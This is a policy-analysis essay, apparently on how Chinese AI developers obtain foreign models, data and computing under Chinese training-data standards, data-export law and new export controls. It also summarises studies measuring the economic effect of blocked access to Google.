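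The essay may understate the ways a lab can use a stronger model during reinforcement learning. Anthropic says distillers also had Claude write large numbers of practice problems, and that DeepSeek had it grade answers. A lab could use both for reinforcement learning without copying any of Claude's solutions. Anthropic's claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models isn't established either. Neither side has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the distilled data.

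### How far the barriers leak

The barriers around American models do little to stop an individual programmer in China. Qian writes that she used Claude in mainland China through a VPN server in Singapore without triggering an identity check. In April 2026, Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person, and she suggests that users in China are part of the reason. Each time the AI companies have added a new check, businesses have emerged to help users get around it.

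Resold access can also supply enough data for a big lab, if Anthropic's figures are right. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days. But a lab can't fully trust the answers it gets this way. The September advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so the lab could end up training on deliberately worsened data.

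Most of this resold access gets around American restrictions. The Great Firewall apparently doesn't block Claude, so relays for Claude mainly evade Anthropic's own restrictions. China's controls affect the terms of access more than access itself. Because no company can lawfully sell Claude or GPT in the mainland, buyers can't get an enforceable contract or a supplier they could hold responsible. A student can accept that for a cheap coding assistant, but a bank or hospital can't send its records through an anonymous server. A start-up that builds its product on a relay can lose its supply overnight, and it can also lose money it has paid in advance, as Guapi's customers did.

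## Rules on foreign training data and foreign models

A developer that gets foreign text or a foreign model into China can experiment with it but must account for it before launching a public service. The Interim Measures require only that training data and base models come from lawful sources. Technical standards provide the details, and companies use them to prepare the safety assessment that accompanies a filing.

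The first was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually known by its number, TC260-003. TC260, the national committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published it in February 2024, four months after an earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023).

Two national standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), one of the two agencies that issue such standards, took effect on 1 November 2025. They are *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654, and its companion, *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), or GB/T 45652, which deals only with training data.

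The rules on foreign material changed a good deal between versions:

| Subject | October 2023 draft | TC260-003, February 2024 | GB/T 45654, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources with over 5 per cent illegal or unhealthy content | Providers must blacklist them | Providers may not collect or train on them | Same as TC260-003 |
| Foreign data | Providers must combine it with domestic data | Providers that need it must combine it with domestic data | Same as TC260-003 |
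| Information blocked under Chinese rules | Banned | Banned, in broader terms | No rule |
| Foundation models without a filing | Banned, even in research and development | Banned as the third-party base of a public service | No rule |
| Supply security of chips, software and tools | No rule | Providers must assess it | No rule |

### Recommended standards in a compulsory process

None of these documents is a law. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and TC260-003, a technical document, ranked lower still. But a company that files a service under TC260-003 must assess itself against every clause and submit a report signed by its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety assessment and for legal affairs. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a commentary on the document's release, counts TC260-003 among the provisional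 rules that companies widely follow because regulators favour them.

TC260-003 allows a company that doesn't meet a clause to explain how another measure achieves the same safety effect. GB/T 45654 puts its assessment methods in an appendix marked "for reference", though its introduction says the standard supports filing and registration. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated GB/T 45654, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

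Official figures count completed filings and not refusals, so outsiders can't tell how often an application fails because of its training data.

### The 5 per cent test

Before collecting data from a source, a provider must examine a sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. It must check again after collection, and may not train on a source that fails this second check. The standards list 29 relevant risks. Some are political, such as inciting separatism or harming the image of the state. Others include pornography, discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy, so a foreign site can fail for reasons unrelated to China.

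The rule excludes any source in which more than 5 per cent of the sampled material is bad. If a lab samples 1,000 pages from a foreign news site and its reviewers mark 60 as bad, the lab has to give up the whole site, including the pages nobody objects to. If they mark only 50, the site passes.

The result depends partly on luck, and neither TC260-003 nor GB/T 45654 sets a minimum sample size for this test. If 6 per cent of a large site's pages are bad, the site will pass about 10 per cent of the time with a random sample of 1,000 pages and about 44 per cent of the time with a sample of 100. A lab that wants to use a borderline site therefore has a reason to keep its samples small. GB/T 45654 suggests that assessors check at least a tenth of a lab's records of these tests. Those checks would catch missing paperwork more easily than a sample that was unrepresentative by chance or chosen to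 help the site pass.

The result also depends on what counts as a source. TC260-003 didn't define the term, but a note in GB/T 45654 says that a source can be a domain name, a data provider or an open-source training dataset. A lab that crawls the news site itself would presumably test the domain. If 600 of the site's 10,000 pages are bad, the domain fails and the lab can't collect the pages from it. But suppose an open dataset of a million pages already includes all 10,000. If 2 per cent of the other pages are bad, the dataset contains 20,400 bad pages, or 2.04 per cent. The dataset passes, so the lab may collect the same 10,000 pages as part of it.

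Providers have to screen all their training data with keywords, classification models or manual checks and remove illegal or unhealthy content. To test the result, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which no more than 4 per cent may be bad. Software examines at least a tenth of the data, with a limit of 2 per cent. The example dataset would probably pass the manual test without any filtering. Removing about 410 of its 20,400 bad pages would bring it to the limit for the software test. The filtering rule is much stricter than the tests because it requires providers to remove bad content and sets no acceptable remainder.

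If a dataset contains only links, however, the standard treats any linked material a lab trains on as data the lab collected itself. This particularly affects image datasets, since some distribute web addresses instead of pictures.

The companion standard, GB/T 45652, requires every source to supply at least 1 per cent of the data of its type, such as text in one language. Read literally, this limits each type to 100 sources. A web crawl draws on millions of domains, so it could comply only if the entire crawl counted as one source. A lab would then do better to download a large ready-made collection than to crawl many small sites itself. However, the standard's own evaluation section seems to apply the 1 per cent to each kind of source, such as websites or users, which would be easy to meet.

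### Mixing foreign and domestic data

All versions of the rules say that providers should combine foreign and domestic data "reasonably", and none gives a ratio. The October 2023 draft applied this to all providers, and its English translators read it as a demand for more foreign-language content. TC260-003 added the condition that foreign data must be necessary. Under GB/T 45654, a provider whose records show no foreign data also passes, and providers have no duty to add foreign data to a domestic collection.

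"Foreign" data is data from outside mainland China, whatever its language. For this purpose, a Taiwanese newspaper published in Chinese is foreign, while an English-language newspaper from Beijing is domestic.

GB/T 45652 requires the combination within each training batch. The standard also tells providers to keep batches apart and label them so that they can trace the contents. This suggests that a batch is a much larger portion of data than in the usual machine-learning sense, where it is the small group of examples that a model processes in one step.

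This rule probably has little effect on a leading lab, which needs plenty of Chinese text anyway to serve its Chinese users. It could be more of a problem for a start-up that wants to fine-tune a model on a specialised English dataset, such as chemistry papers. The start-up would have to add some domestic data, and the standards don't say whether that data must also be about chemistry.

### The ban on blocked information

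Clause 5.1(d) of TC260-003 bans training on information blocked under China's cybersecurity laws, regulations and policy documents. The October 2023 draft mentioned only laws and cited Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law as an example, which the final text dropped. Under Article 50, the authorities order domestic networks to stop transmitting prohibited information and have it blocked when it comes from abroad. Geopolitechs considers the added term "policy" more ambiguous.

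The clause could be read to cover only the prohibited information itself, such as an article calling for Taiwanese independence, or everything on a site that the Great Firewall blocks. English Wikipedia could probably pass the test for sources, because Chinese censors would likely object to far fewer than 5 per cent of its articles. Under the broader reading of the clause, however, a lab couldn't use any of them, even the one on linear algebra, because the site is blocked.

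The broad reading would also be hard to comply with. China doesn't publish its blocklist, so a lab would have to test each domain from inside the country, and a lab in Zhengzhou could get different results from one in Shanghai.

GB/T 45654 has no such ban, either in its chapters on training data, models and safety measures or in its two appendices. GB/T 45652 doesn't contain one either. The clause was already missing from SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), the draft national standard that appeared in May 2024, less than three months after TC260-003. The drafters didn't restore it during the almost one year before they issued the final text.

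They gave no reason. They may have thought the clause unworkable, or unnecessary because labs have to filter out illegal content anyway. The change matters more for harmless pages on blocked sites than for prohibited material. A lab still has to remove an article on Taiwanese independence, but under the current standard, a reviewer no longer has grounds to object to an article on linear algebra from the same site. Nothing in GB/T 45654 indicates that it replaces TC260-003, so a cautious reviewer could still consult the older document.

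### Foreign models in public services

Under Clause 6(a) of TC260-003, a provider that built its service on another company's foundation model had to choose one with a filing. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular products. The October draft would also have banned the use of unfiled models in research and development, which would have stopped a provider's engineers from studying Llama.

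Geopolitechs warned that many Chinese start-ups using Llama 2 would suffer if regulators enforced the final rule, and suggested that the government might be signalling that China needed its own "sovereign" models. Meta had little reason to file a model in a country where it offered no AI service, so a start-up could not build a public chatbot on Llama, although it could legally download the model from a mirror and test it for months.

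GB/T 45654 also omits this rule, as did the May 2024 draft. The standard only recommends that providers tell the public which foundation model they use. Using Llama is still legally risky, because the Interim Measures require foundation models to have lawful sources and regulators can decide what counts as lawful.

The registration system also favours models that are already filed. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), local regulators register applications that call a filed model directly, while other services go through national filing.

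| | By end of 2024 | Added in 2025 | By end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National filings | 302 | 446 | 748 |
| Local registrations | 105 | 330 | 435 |

Local registrations roughly quadrupled in a year. A start-up that calls Qwen or DeepSeek can register locally, which is presumably simpler, but one that runs Llama on its own servers probably can't. This incentive to use Chinese models has much the same effect as the old rule, though it leaves a determined company more choice.

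Avoiding foreign models also puts a start-up at much less of a disadvantage than it did in early 2024, now that more developers build on Qwen than on Llama.

TC260-003 also told providers to assess whether their supply of chips, software and tools was stable and would continue. This clause was mainly a response to possible foreign restrictions. It remained in the May 2024 draft but not in the final standard.

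### What Chinese labs report using

Chinese labs have continued to train on foreign text under these rules. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2025) compiles what the developers of five open-weight model families disclosed. For several models, the details come from reports on earlier versions.

| Model | Developer | Trillion tokens | Stated sources | Stated languages |
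|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 18 | Public web documents, encyclopedias, books, code | Many, with much English and Chinese |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 14.8 | Unclear | English, Chinese and others |
| InternLM3 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 4 | Web pages, mainly from Common Crawl; papers, patents, books | English and Chinese web pages make up 86.46 per cent |
| Yi-1.5 | 01.AI | 3.1 | Common Crawl (80 per cent), encyclopedias, books, papers, code | English and Chinese |
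| Baichuan2 | Baichuan | 2.6 | Web pages, books, papers, code | Unclear |

These models date from early 2025 or before, and their developers may have changed their methods since. The disclosures are also vague. Alibaba doesn't say which encyclopedias it used or how much of the text was English, and DeepSeek says even less about its sources.

Common Crawl, which two of the labs name, is an American non-profit that regularly publishes free copies of a large part of the public web. Its crawler runs outside China, so the Great Firewall doesn't affect what it collects from foreign sites. A Chinese lab that downloads a copy gets pages from many sites that its engineers can't open in a browser. The lab needs one successful transfer across the border rather than a separate connection to each blocked site.

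A large lab can manage this amount of text. At four bytes per token, Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens would take up about 72 terabytes, which an engineer could carry on a few hard drives or download in just over eight days at 100 megabytes per second. A start-up with a 100-megabit-per-second leased line would need more than two months, but few start-ups train a model of that size from scratch.

Under the broad reading of the ban on blocked information, labs would have had to remove every page that came from a blocked site. Their use of Common Crawl makes it unlikely that regulators expected this. Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose InternLM web data came mainly from Common Crawl, helped draft TC260-003. 01.AI later helped draft both national standards, and DeepSeek helped draft GB/T 45654. Labs may have removed such pages without mentioning it, but an industry that relied so heavily on foreign crawls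 is unlikely to have written a rule against using them.

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of the training data in the models' behaviour. They compared six Chinese and four Western models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 21 languages and language variants. They tested reading comprehension and how well each model predicted a text in another language compared with the same text in English. The two groups had very similar strengths and weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.93 across languages. The only exception was Mandarin, in which the Chinese models did better.

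The researchers think that shared training resources and pressure to do well on the same international benchmarks may explain the similarity. Their comparison somewhat overstates it, because one of the six "Chinese" models was a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned. The tests measured command of languages, so a lab could match its Western competitors in English and still have fewer scientific papers or less computer code to train on. But a lab short of English text in general would probably have done worse in English than those competitors, and the results show no sign of that.

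### Video, forums and licensed data

Video is harder to get than text. Common Crawl collects web pages but not video, so a lab that wants YouTube videos has to download them from the site, which China blocks. At one gigabyte per hour, a million hours of video would take up a petabyte, about 14 times as much as Qwen2.5's text, and downloading it at 100 megabytes per second would take almost four months. A lab with an overseas office could download the videos there, but Google, which owns YouTube, restricts automated copying. Chinese video platforms offer a partial substitute, especially to ByteDance, which owns one of the largest.

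Forum posts pose fewer technical problems but more legal ones. Reddit, for example, has restricted crawlers and sold licences to American AI companies. The Chinese standards reinforce such restrictions by forbidding providers to collect data that its owner has prohibited others from collecting, including through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that crawlers should avoid. A lab that obeyed this rule would lose access to sites that a less scrupulous foreign competitor might copy anyway. Older posts are easier to get because they are already in open datasets, and the lab only has to comply with the datasets' licences.

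Under GB/T 45654, a data seller must make commitments about the data's source, quality and safety and support them with evidence. A foreign publisher may not want to promise that its archive is safe by Chinese standards, or may prefer not to sell to a Chinese lab for reasons unrelated to Chinese rules.

GB/T 45652 requires providers that fine-tune on text generated by another AI service to record the supplier, the version and the date. A lab that distilled Claude through a relay, in breach of Anthropic's terms, would therefore have to keep a record of the breach. That record could be wrong if the relay had substituted another model.

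### The supply of good Chinese text

Chinese labs can't make up for every gap by collecting more data at home. Much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat that outside crawlers can't easily read, and the CAC's clean-up campaigns remove part of what people publish on open sites. The Mandarin results from Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese labs still find more good Chinese text than Western labs do, or make better use of it. Any scarcity also affects Western labs, although they depend less on Chinese text.

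The Great Firewall has also reduced the amount of Chinese text that exists outside the mainland. China has blocked all of Chinese Wikipedia since May 2015. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) cites an estimate that the site lost about 3 million page views a day as a result. It also cites research on an earlier block, in 2005, after which even contributors outside the mainland wrote less, apparently because they had fewer readers. A lab can easily download all of Chinese Wikipedia through a server abroad, but the site contains less text than it would have without the blocks.

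Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, benefited from the block. In 2019 it had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Its contributors must register under their real names, and reviewers check every edit before publication. On sensitive subjects such as national leaders, contributors may cite only government media. It had no entry for the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protests, and when Yang and Roberts tried to create one, the site returned an error.

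Yang and Roberts tested what happens when developers train on Baidu Baike instead of Chinese Wikipedia. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Other researchers had trained a set on each encyclopedia with the same method. For each political term, Yang and Roberts calculated its average similarity to positive words, such as "stability", and subtracted its average similarity to negative words, such as "chaos". They then divided the difference between the two encyclopedias' scores by the standard deviation. By convention, a result of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

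In the Baidu Baike version, words related to democracy scored 0.50 lower and words related to freedom 0.62 lower, while words for the Communist Party scored 1.05 higher. The results depended partly on the comparison words, and the difference for freedom almost disappeared with a general list of positive and negative terms.

The researchers next used both sets of embeddings to classify news headlines as positive or negative. They trained three types of classifier on the same labelled headlines and tested them on more than 12,000 others, most of which contained politically sensitive terms.

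| Classifier | Accuracy with Baidu Baike | Accuracy with Chinese Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 76.83% | 76.29% |
| Support vector machine | 77.12% | 76.68% |
| TextCNN, a small neural network | 82.84% | 81.60% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same, but the errors differed. Classifiers that used Baidu Baike tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action more negatively. One gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does.

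This is weak evidence that a developer can train on censored text without losing general ability. Baidu Baike was much larger than Chinese Wikipedia, which may have made up for losses due to censorship, and a censored encyclopedia as small as Chinese Wikipedia might have done worse. Yang and Roberts say they can't separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the two sites. Classifying headlines is also a simple task compared with what current models do, and a lab today would train on both encyclopedias along with trillions of tokens from elsewhere.

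Crawling the web from abroad doesn't remove government influence from the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports 118 million articles from state media around the world in FineWeb, a large open collection of web pages that Hugging Face publishes. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, link such material to commercial models, which describe China's institutions more favourably when users ask in Chinese than in English.

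State media can make up a large part of the text available in smaller languages. They account for 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur text in FineWeb. Wang and colleagues found that Chinese models were no better than Western ones at China's minority languages, although Chinese labs might be expected to have better sources for Uyghur, which millions of people in Xinjiang speak. Some of the Chinese models couldn't even identify a text as Uyghur or Kazakh.

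## Rules on sending data out of China

China's data-export laws apply when a lab sends data out of the country, such as chat logs to a data centre in Malaysia, a customer list to Claude or patients' scans to a co-author in London. They don't limit what a lab can bring in, so their effect on access to foreign resources is indirect. A lab gets less out of a foreign model, cloud or research partner if it can't send the data the work requires.

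### The laws and the thresholds

Two laws took effect in 2021. The Data Security Law covers data whose misuse could harm the country. It sets strict rules for "important data" and stricter ones for "core data", which bears on national security and the basic functioning of the economy. The Personal Information Protection Law covers information about identifiable people, but not anonymised data. It gives extra protection to "sensitive" information, such as medical records, bank accounts, location histories and anything about a child under 14.

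A company can export personal information through one of three procedures. In a security assessment, the CAC reviews the transfer before it begins. With a standard contract, the company and the foreign recipient sign a CAC template, and the company files the signed copy. Certification requires an approved body to examine how the company handles such transfers.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024), in force since 22 March 2024, set out which procedure a company needs:

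| What the company sends abroad | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people | None |
| Non-sensitive information on at least 100,000 but fewer than 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
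| Sensitive information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment |

The totals restart each 1 January and cover the whole company, so two departments that each send data on 60,000 different people together pass the first threshold. These thresholds don't apply to operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids, which generally need an assessment to export any personal information.

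Some transfers need no procedure, however many people's data they involve. These include transfers necessary for a customer's foreign booking or payment, for managing staff, or in an emergency. Pilot free-trade zones can also draw up their own lists of restricted data, and companies there may send anything not on the list abroad without a procedure. Companies using these exemptions must still meet the privacy law's other requirements, which include telling people about the transfer, assessing its effect on their privacy and, where required, getting their separate consent.

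The 2024 Provisions relaxed the rules considerably. Under the CAC's *Security Assessment Measures for Data Provision Abroad* (2022), a company that handled personal information on more than 1 million people needed an assessment before exporting any personal information, a rule that would have applied to the developer of any popular chatbot. So did a company that had exported information on 100,000 people since the start of the previous year. The Provisions count only what a company exports, and only in the current year. They also made an assessment valid for three years instead of two, according to Inside Privacy's *China Eases Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows*. Detailed rules for certification followed on 1 January 2026.

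### Important data

The 2024 Provisions reduce the risk that officials will decide, after a transfer, that the data was important. Companies must still identify and declare important data, but they don't have to treat data as important when exporting it unless a government department or region has notified them or published that classification. The State Council's Network Data Security Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, repeat this protection and rank above the Provisions.

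Most text that a language model learns from is unlikely to be important data. The category matters more for AI systems that work in the physical world. China's 2021 rules on car data, for example, classify street video as important data if it shows faces or number plates. A self-driving company that wants to train on such video in a foreign data centre needs a security assessment, even for a single recording. It could blur the faces and plates first, but its model would then learn from altered images.

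University groups can send data from academic cooperation abroad without an export procedure if it contains neither personal information nor important data, so they can share code, benchmark scores or weather records with a foreign partner. Medical researchers benefit least from this exemption, because health information about identifiable people is sensitive and sending even one patient's scan abroad requires a contract or certification.

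### Foreign users' data

Suppose a student in Brazil asks a chatbot hosted in Hangzhou to improve a job application that contains the student's name, address and work history. When the server sends back the revised application, personal information leaves China. If such replies counted towards the totals that trigger a security assessment, a lab with a million foreign users might need an assessment just to answer them.

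Article 4 of the Provisions exempts personal information that a company collected abroad, processed in China and then sent out again, provided that the company added no personal information or important data from China during the processing. The exemption lets Chinese labs serve foreign customers from China. It also helps them collect foreign-language conversations that they couldn't find on Chinese websites, though the customers' own countries may restrict sending such data to China.

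The condition gives labs a reason to keep foreign and domestic data apart. A lab in Hangzhou that combines Brazilian and Chinese chat logs into one training set can't use the exemption to send that set to a data centre abroad. The Provisions don't address what happens when a model trained on Chinese users' logs answers a Brazilian user. The answer probably adds no Chinese personal information unless it repeats details about someone in the training data.

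### Fine-tuning in Malaysia

A hypothetical Chinese company has a chatbot with 600,000 users in China and wants to fine-tune a model on their chat logs, which include account names and phone numbers, using rented servers in Malaysia. It doesn't run critical infrastructure, it has exported no other data this year, and nobody has classified its data as important.

If none of the logs contain sensitive information, the company needs a standard contract or certification, because 600,000 is between the two thresholds. The standard contract is fairly quick because the company can begin the transfer once the contract takes effect, without waiting for the CAC to approve it.

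People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts. If the logs of 600,000 users contain sensitive information about 2 per cent of them, that is 12,000 people, which is over the limit of 10,000, so the company needs a security assessment to send the logs abroad. An app popular with schoolchildren could reach the limit even if its users disclosed nothing private, because all personal information about children under 14 is sensitive.

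An assessment normally takes up to 45 working days after the CAC accepts the application, and longer in complicated cases. The company must first explain why the transfer is necessary. A company that chose Malaysia because it could rent American chips there would have to explain why it couldn't do the work in China.

The company could instead send a sample. The thresholds count people, not conversations, so if each user has had 50 conversations, 90,000 users' logs contain 4.5 million conversations, which is plenty for most fine-tuning. At the same 2 per cent rate, 1,800 of these users would have revealed something sensitive. The company would need a standard contract to send their logs, or it could remove them and send the other 88,200 users' logs without any procedure. But its filter would have to catch every sensitive conversation, and the company would still have to give users the notice,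 and get any consent, that the privacy law requires.

Anonymised logs would fall outside the law, but deleting names and phone numbers is often not enough to anonymise them. A user who mentions a small town, a rare job and a recent divorce may still be identifiable.

The rules would also apply if the company sent data to its own subsidiary in Malaysia, because the subsidiary is a separate recipient abroad. The CAC's guide for applicants treats remote access as an export too, so if an engineer in Singapore opens the logs on a server in Shanghai, the company has exported them even though the files haven't moved.

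A crawl of the Chinese web for pre-training includes the names of far more than a million people, so sending it from Shanghai to Malaysia probably requires an assessment. A lab can avoid the assessment by downloading Common Crawl directly to its servers in Malaysia. The export rules therefore hinder using a company's own customer data abroad more than they hinder training there on public text.

### Records pasted into a foreign model

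The 2022 measures apply when a company provides personal information or important data from its Chinese operations to someone abroad. On a plain reading, this includes even short text that an employee types into a chat window.

A programmer at an online shop might paste 200 customer records into Claude to find out why a file won't load. The shop probably needs no export procedure if the records contain only names and phone numbers. If they also contain bank account numbers, it needs a standard contract or certification however few customers are involved, as the law firm Han Kun notes in its summary of the Provisions.

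The shop would struggle to get either, because Anthropic has no reason to sign a CAC contract with a customer it refuses to serve, and relay operators are often anonymous. So in practice, the shop has no lawful way to send these records to Claude.

Coding agents make accidental exports more likely because they choose which files to send. An agent debugging an error may open a test database containing real customers' details, and the programmer may never notice. Companies would also find it hard to count their annual exports, because the total includes everything that employees paste, which few companies are likely to record.

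Regulators would have trouble detecting a single prompt containing customer data, but an inspection or a data leak could reveal it. A company can replace real names with invented ones, or run an open-weight model on its own servers so that no data leaves China. A bank may find it simpler to ban foreign models altogether, but then its programmers can't use them even for tasks that involve no customer data.

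### The order to unwind the Manus deal

In 2026, the Chinese government also tightened its control over AI companies and technology leaving the country. The best-known case is Manus, a start-up whose AI agent attracted wide attention in spring 2025. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks.

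In April 2026, the government prohibited the purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to unwind it. The decision came from the Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Working Mechanism, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. It was a ruling on foreign investment, not data exports. In August, Manus announced that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again.

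The order could reduce what Chinese developers receive from abroad. Meta's money was the most obvious loss. An American owner would probably also have given Manus easier access to American models and computing, since Anthropic's restrictions depend on who owns a company. Other founders now know that moving to Singapore may not free them to sell, and foreign investors may pay less for a stake in a company they can't later sell to an American buyer. The government presumably hopes that such companies will stay in China and share their skills there, though Manus's core staff had already left.

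The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, says that besides Manus, the authorities have investigated other AI start-ups that moved abroad, to find out whether they broke export-control laws.

In early June, the State Council issued outbound investment regulations covering overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology, data and national security. They took effect on 1 July. 荣 describes them as a way to control where AI companies and their shares go. The rules could make it slower to buy a foreign data company or set up a subsidiary with its own computing, which would weaken one of the main ways large labs get round the Great Firewall. Any delay will depend on how officials apply the rules to an ordinary research office, which isn't yet clear.

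### From private talks to a draft list

No decision was announced after the summer meetings between the commerce ministry and leading AI companies. The Straits Times reports that participants discussed limits on both closed and more open models, which might apply only to future releases. Officials also raised the idea of restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups and treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences. At a separate meeting in May, legal experts proposed keeping the most sensitive models inside China or barring their public release.

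On 16 October, the ministries of commerce and science then formally proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November.

The announcement immediately required companies to register before exporting any of these technologies, and the requirement lasts until the revised list comes into force. It applies if they sell the technology, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, as Manus would have done, and it covers exports already under way. Companies must give details of the recipient, the destination and the intended use, but the requirement doesn't ban the exports.

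For large language models, 荣 reports that the draft would restrict exports of core technology that meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters; or
- it ranks among the world's ten most capable.

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. A model trained on 18 trillion tokens, like Qwen2.5, would reach the first limit with about 930 billion parameters if it used all of them for every token. Many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, so they may reach 2 trillion parameters before they reach that limit. 荣 lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as above that size.

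The draft also connects model exports to the data laws. According to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article by the state-media account 玉渊谭天, companies could not export a model trained on core data and would need a licence to export one trained on important data, whatever its size. A self-driving company that trained a model in China on video of faces and number plates might therefore need permission to export the model as well as the video.

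The effect on Chinese labs depends on how they offer their models abroad. The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained which routes the draft would cover:

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft | What the lab can get back |
|---|---|---|
| API, website or app | Not covered | Income, users' conversations |
| Open release | Automatic licence; not covered if already public | Derivatives, bug reports |
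| Company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence | Income, foreign computing |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Licence | Fees, specialist feedback |

An automatic licence is supposed to let a company export as soon as it files. The draft would therefore leave the most valuable exchanges mostly open, and is much milder than the ideas discussed in May and over the summer. But it would give officials a procedure they could later make stricter. 玉渊谭天 reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week, then released models openly and licensed them abroad. The account has an interest in reassuring readers, but its report suggests that registration hasn't stopped such releases.

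Labs that train abroad may face more difficulty. The spokesperson promised automatic licences to companies that build and run their own computing centres overseas, but didn't mention rented servers. The company in the fine-tuning example can send its model's weights to Malaysia freely if it uses a public Qwen model. A leading lab continuing to train its own unreleased 2-trillion-parameter model on rented servers might need an ordinary licence, unless the work qualified as joint research, which also gets an automatic licence.

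Other countries' reactions could also reduce what Chinese labs receive. The trade expert Wendy Cutler warned that the United States might retaliate with its own restrictions, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). Foreign developers may become more cautious even if every licence is granted. Before the draft appeared, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* advised readers whose products depended on a Chinese open model to keep a backup provider. Developers who switch to the backup will no longer improve the Chinese model.

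## What studies of blocked access have measured

Economists cannot observe the same Chinese lab both with and without the controls, so they estimate the effect of a block from natural experiments, in which one group suddenly loses access to something while a similar group keeps it. They usually measure how each group changed after the block and subtract one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if the value of patents fell by 5 per cent in the blocked group and rose by 3 per cent in the other, the estimated effect is a loss of about 8 per cent. The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the block.

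No study so far has examined a leading AI lab. The closest ones cover inventors and companies that lost access to Google, and programmers who lost access to ChatGPT.

### Losing Google

Google closed its Chinese search site in 2010 after a public confrontation with the Chinese government. Some people in mainland China kept using Google until 1 June 2014, when the government blocked Google's search engine and other services.

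Zheng and Wang (2020) studied the 2014 block in *Shadow of the great firewall*. According to their summary of the work, they matched patents that inventors in China had filed in the United States with similar patents from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, the economic value of the Chinese inventions fell by around 8 per cent, or $57,000, compared with the others.

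After the block, inventors in China could still open scientific websites and databases directly, but they had lost a way of finding documents. Zheng and Wang argue that inventors tend to look for ideas close to what they already know, and that Google helps them notice and understand work in unfamiliar fields. Their results fit this explanation. Inventors drew less on technologies and ideas far from their own after the block. The effect was weaker for inventors with many collaborators, who could presumably ask them instead, and stronger in fields close to science.

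The estimate is based on inventors who file patents in the United States, who are a select group. It would also include the effect of anything else that happened to Chinese inventors, but not to their neighbours, after mid-2014. However, some inventors probably kept using Google through a VPN, so the loss for those who were actually cut off may have been larger than 8 per cent.

In *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, Kong, Lin and colleagues studied Google's earlier departure by comparing companies within China. They treated a company as affected if it had cited foreign patents before Google left. These companies then produced fewer and less influential patents than the others, and the loss was large and persistent. It was greater in industries dominated by foreign technology, in regions with local web filters and for companies with few other sources of foreign information.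 The affected companies also cited fewer foreign patents, which is consistent with finding less foreign work.

The online appendix to *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* includes a version of the test that dates the change to 2012. Converted from logarithms, its figures show a fall of roughly 29 per cent in patents and roughly 38 per cent in citations. The appendix also illustrates why Baidu was a poor substitute for Google. When the researchers searched for the number of an American patent, Google returned pages about the patent, while Baidu treated the number once as a parcel tracking number and once as a sum of foreign currency.

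A 29 per cent loss seems too large to attribute to Google's departure alone. Companies that had cited foreign patents must already have filed patents of their own, while the comparison group could include companies that were only starting to file. If these newcomers were catching up in those years, the experienced companies would have seemed to fall behind even if Google had stayed. The researchers compared companies in the same industry and province, which rules out many other explanations but not necessarily this one.

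They found a similar pattern among independent inventors, who work outside companies and institutions. Those who had cited foreign patents became 4.3 percentage points less likely than the others to file a successful patent application in a given year.

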